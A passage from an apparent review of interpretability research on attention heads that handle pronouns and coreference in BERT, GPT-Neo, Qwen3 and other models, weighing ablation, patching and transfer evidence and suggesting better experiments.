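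*On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (2021) reports that in both English and multilingual BERT, heads in the middle layers matter more than those at the top or bottom. The tests covered general language tasks, and a middle-layer head could matter for many reasons unrelated to pronouns, so the result doesn't clearly support Brandl and colleagues' remark about pronouns and the middle and deeper layers.

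No one appears to have switched off head 5-4 and measured the effect on a coreference task. A small effect would be hard to interpret, because other heads might also link pronouns to their antecedents, as Tikhonov and Ryabinin's results with randomly picked heads suggest. An informative test would switch off head 5-4 alone, then together with the other heads that favour antecedents, and compare each result with switching off the same number of random heads. Rogers and colleagues object more fundamentally that ablation studies assume a given piece of knowledge is located in particular heads or layers.

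### *She* after *Jane*, *he* after *Mike*

The best sources of causal evidence about single heads and pronouns are studies of models that process text from left to right and predict the next word. In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) studied how GPT-Neo, a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, predicts *she* or *he* after a typically female or male name. They used path patching to measure how much each head contributed to the difference between the two words' logits, the scores the model turns into probabilities.

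Head 14 of layer 17 had the largest effect, changing the difference by 5.0 on average. A change of 5 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 150. Two other heads, in layers 13 and 15, changed the difference by 3.1 and 1.2. The same three heads had the largest effects on the choice between *her* and *him*, at 2.9, 1.9 and 1.9. GPT-Neo therefore uses largely the same heads for subject and object pronouns.

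Dunefsky and Cohan had also tried to predict the important heads from the model's trained weights, without running it on the sentences. This worked for these three heads, but the head that ranked first for *she* and *he*, in layer 18, had little effect when they intervened on it. They suggest that this head may be well suited to passing on gender but may not attend to the name.

The same information about gender also influenced which occupation GPT-Neo predicted for a person, so these heads aren't specific to pronouns. The results also don't show how the model picks an antecedent, because the task was to match a pronoun to the gender of a name.

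### *Them* for Mary and her sister

*A Circuit for Plural Reference*, by Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, comes closer to studying reference. The main experiments use Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with 16 heads each. Given *When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at*, the model can continue with *them* or *her*. If *her bike* replaces *her sister*, *them* fits much less well, because people don't usually wave at bikes. The researchers generated 300 prompts of each kind and kept only the *sister* prompts for which the model predicted the plural.

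They then replaced parts of the model's activity on a *sister* prompt with the corresponding parts from a *bike* prompt. They measured the effect as the percentage change in the probability of *them*:

$$M = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{before}}} \times 100$$

A fall from 0.60 to 0.45, for instance, gives an $M$ of −25. Path patching the attention of whole layers showed a direct effect only at layer 23. Patching single heads identified heads 12 and 13 of that layer (L23H12 and L23H13), which the researchers call pronoun selection heads. The paper shows the size of these effects only as colours in a chart.

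The attention of the two heads fits the name. L23H12 attends from *at*, the last word of the prompt, to both *Mary* and *sister* in the plural version, but only to *Mary* in the version with the bike. The more a head attended to the second noun over the first, the more probable the plural pronoun was, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 for the two heads. These correlations combine both kinds of prompt, so they have the same weakness as Schulz's correlations across English and French. They also don't measure the heads' effect on the pronoun, so the patching is better evidence that the heads matter.

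Dang and colleagues next examined what the selection heads respond to. Replacing the heads' queries at the token *at* had no effect, but replacing their keys or values at *sister* sharply lowered the probability of *them*. So by layer 23, the vector for *sister* already contains information that affects the choice between singular and plural. Heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21 help supply this information, and L17H9 has the strongest influence. L17H9 attends from *at* to the whole phrase *Mary and her sister*, but hardly attends to the second noun when *with* replaces *and*. The researchers conclude that L17H9 identifies a possible plural group and passes this information to the selection heads.

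That last step is not fully supported, because a head adds its output to the vector of the word that does the attending. The information L17H9 collects at *at* therefore cannot enter the value vector of the earlier word *sister*. That information could change the selection heads' queries at *at*, but replacing those queries had no effect. L17H9 probably influences the selection heads through what it does at *sister*, and the attention described in the paper may not be why the head matters.

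Another head, L13H6, most resembles head 5-4. It attends from pronouns already in the text to their antecedents, such as from *her* to *Mary* and from *he* to *John*. When the researchers added the pronoun *them* to the prompt, the head attended to the whole phrase *Mary and her sister*. Intervening on L13H6 affected about 25% of the probability difference. This is some of the best evidence that a head with this pattern can affect a prediction, although the model was predicting the next pronoun, not what *her* or *he* referred to.

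The attention patterns also appeared in a smaller Qwen3 model and in GPT2-medium. But the researchers say the circuit may not be specific to coreference. A feed-forward network in a late layer also had a strong effect, which they did not explain. The task measures a preference, since *her* would be an acceptable continuation even after *Mary and her sister*.

### Binding, recency and stereotype

RUFF, the dataset that tests whether models keep using a person's pronoun, has a correct answer for every text. Trinley and colleagues used it to study ten models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. One text refers to a technician as *they* and then to a customer as *she*, and the next sentence needs a pronoun for the technician. Trinley and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms a model might use. In group binding, the model links the technician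 to the stated pronoun and should choose *they*. In recency, it repeats the most recent pronoun and should choose *she*. In stereotype, it follows the stereotype for the job and should choose *he*.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to test whether all three mechanisms (binding, stereotype and recency) exist inside a model. This method looks for a part of one layer's vectors that, when copied from one text into another, changes the model's answer as a given mechanism predicts. They found such a part for each mechanism in the six models they searched this way. At the best layer, the answer changed as predicted in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the mechanism. The parts for binding and stereotype overlapped, while the part for recency was more clearly separate. The layer numbers are uncertain because the paper contradicts itself on some of them, placing binding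 in OLMo-7B at layer 14 in one table and layer 8 in another.

Trinley and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms to predict the probabilities that each of the ten models gave to *he*, *she* and *they*. They report that the combination accounts for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. These percentages are based on Jensen-Shannon similarity, not accuracy. The measure compares two sets of probabilities and is 1 when they are identical, but even a poor prediction can score well. For example, if a model gives the three pronouns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, an uninformative prediction of one third each has a similarity of 0.83.

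Leaving out mechanisms is more informative. Without binding, the similarity never fell by more than 0.024, and in OLMo-13B it rose from 0.953 to 0.975. Leaving out both recency and stereotype usually lowered it the most, for example from 0.915 to 0.700 in the smaller Qwen model. So binding, the mechanism that most resembles pronoun resolution, seems to have added little to the predictions beyond the recency and stereotype shortcuts.

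The researchers also looked for the heads that carry a pronoun to the place where the model uses it. They distinguished a concept-level route, which retrieves the technician and the pronoun as a unit, from a token-level route, which repeats a recent word. They used 50 texts to find the heads for each route and another 50 to test what happened without those heads. The table gives the results for the concept-level route.

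| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| OLMo-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |

In OLMo-1B, removing 11 selected heads reduced the number of correct answers from 47 out of 50 to 8, while removing 11 random heads made little difference. This is strong evidence that the selected heads matter for the task. In Llama, however, removing the selected heads did no more damage than removing random ones.

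It is less clear that the models lost the ability to link a pronoun to a person. In the example Trinley and colleagues give for this test, the technician is *he*, which is also the stereotypical pronoun for the job. Removing the heads could have weakened the stereotype, the pronoun's link to the person, or both, and the researchers conclude that the two share this route. Repeating the ablation only on texts where the stated pronoun goes against the stereotype would separate the two effects.

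The token-level route was spread over many more heads. In OLMo-1B, removing 72 of them lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44, but removing 72 random heads also lowered it by 0.22. In OLMo-13B, removing 61 barely changed accuracy. In Qwen-7B, removing a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Trinley and colleagues think this suggests that the two routes compete, so that a model gives the right answer more often once it stops repeating the latest pronoun. That explanation doesn't fit their printed example, where the latest pronoun in the unaltered text is already the right one. The published token-level figures for Llama-8B and OLMo-7B are also inconsistent.

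### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Ablation can show that a model needs a head for a task, but not what the head does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses four criteria to test how far such evidence supports a claim about a head's role. Removing the head should impair performance on the task. A probe should be able to decode information about the task from the head's output. Restoring the original output should restore performance. Moving the output into a different prompt should also transfer the head's supposed function.

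Quirke studied heads from Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks on arithmetic, comparison, dates, clock times and properties of digits. Quirke ran the full transfer test on about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. Selected heads often met the first three criteria, but none of those tested met the fourth.

The clearest case concerns clock times in Qwen2.5. Removing a set of five heads damaged this task far more than the other tasks, and restoring the leading head's output over the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. To test whether this head determines if the model adds or subtracts, Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the output came from another subtraction prompt. The head had therefore carried over something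 general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

Other claims failed more clearly. Two Llama heads for comparisons met the first three criteria, but transferring their outputs changed the log probability of the expected answer by −0.21 and −0.02. For a Mistral head involved in dates, the change was 0.001.

These failures don't prove that no head in these models carries a transferable instruction, because the method might have missed a real one in the main tests. In one check, Quirke inserted a vector already known to represent a task. When the prompt left the task open, success rose from 26.7% to 80%, but when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, the same vector had no effect.

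None of the tasks involved pronouns, but the criteria also apply to the pronoun heads. Dang and colleagues moved outputs from a prompt about *Mary and her bike* to one about *Mary and her sister*. A useful control would be to insert output from another plural prompt, such as one about Anna and her brother. If that lowered the probability of *them* just as much, the original effect would be due to disruption, not to the difference between a sister and a bike. Distributed alignment search also copies information between texts that call for different pronouns, but it works on parts of a layer's vectors. For individual heads, Trinley and colleagues' main evidence of importance is ablation.

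### From left-to-right models back to BERT

The Qwen and Llama heads have a different function from the one Clark and colleagues attributed to head 5-4. The selection heads work at the end of an unfinished sentence, where the model has to produce a pronoun. In the Swedish sentence pairs, *hen* is already in the text and the model has to interpret it. A model could use different heads to choose a suitable pronoun for a known person and to find the person a given pronoun refers to, although the two tasks use some of the same information.

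BERT also uses words on both sides of the pronoun. A left-to-right model processes *they* in Winograd's sentence before it reaches *feared* or *advocated*, so its vector for *they* is the same in both versions at every layer. No head attending from *they*, not even one like L13H6, could determine whether it refers to the councilmen or the demonstrators, so the model has to resolve the pronoun at a later word. BERT can use *feared* to update the vector for *they*, so it might resolve the pronoun in a part of the network with no counterpart in Qwen3. Trinley and colleagues note that models of BERT's type behave very differently on RUFF, and they did not include any.

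The methods carry over to BERT more easily than the results. A test could leave *hen* visible and mask a later word that depends on who *hen* is, such as *crown* in a text about a queen and a carpenter. Two versions of the text could differ only in which person *hen* refers to. It would be good evidence that BERT uses a head to resolve the pronoun if patching that head's output from one version into the other changed BERT's prediction for the masked word, but patching in its output from a text with the same antecedent did not.
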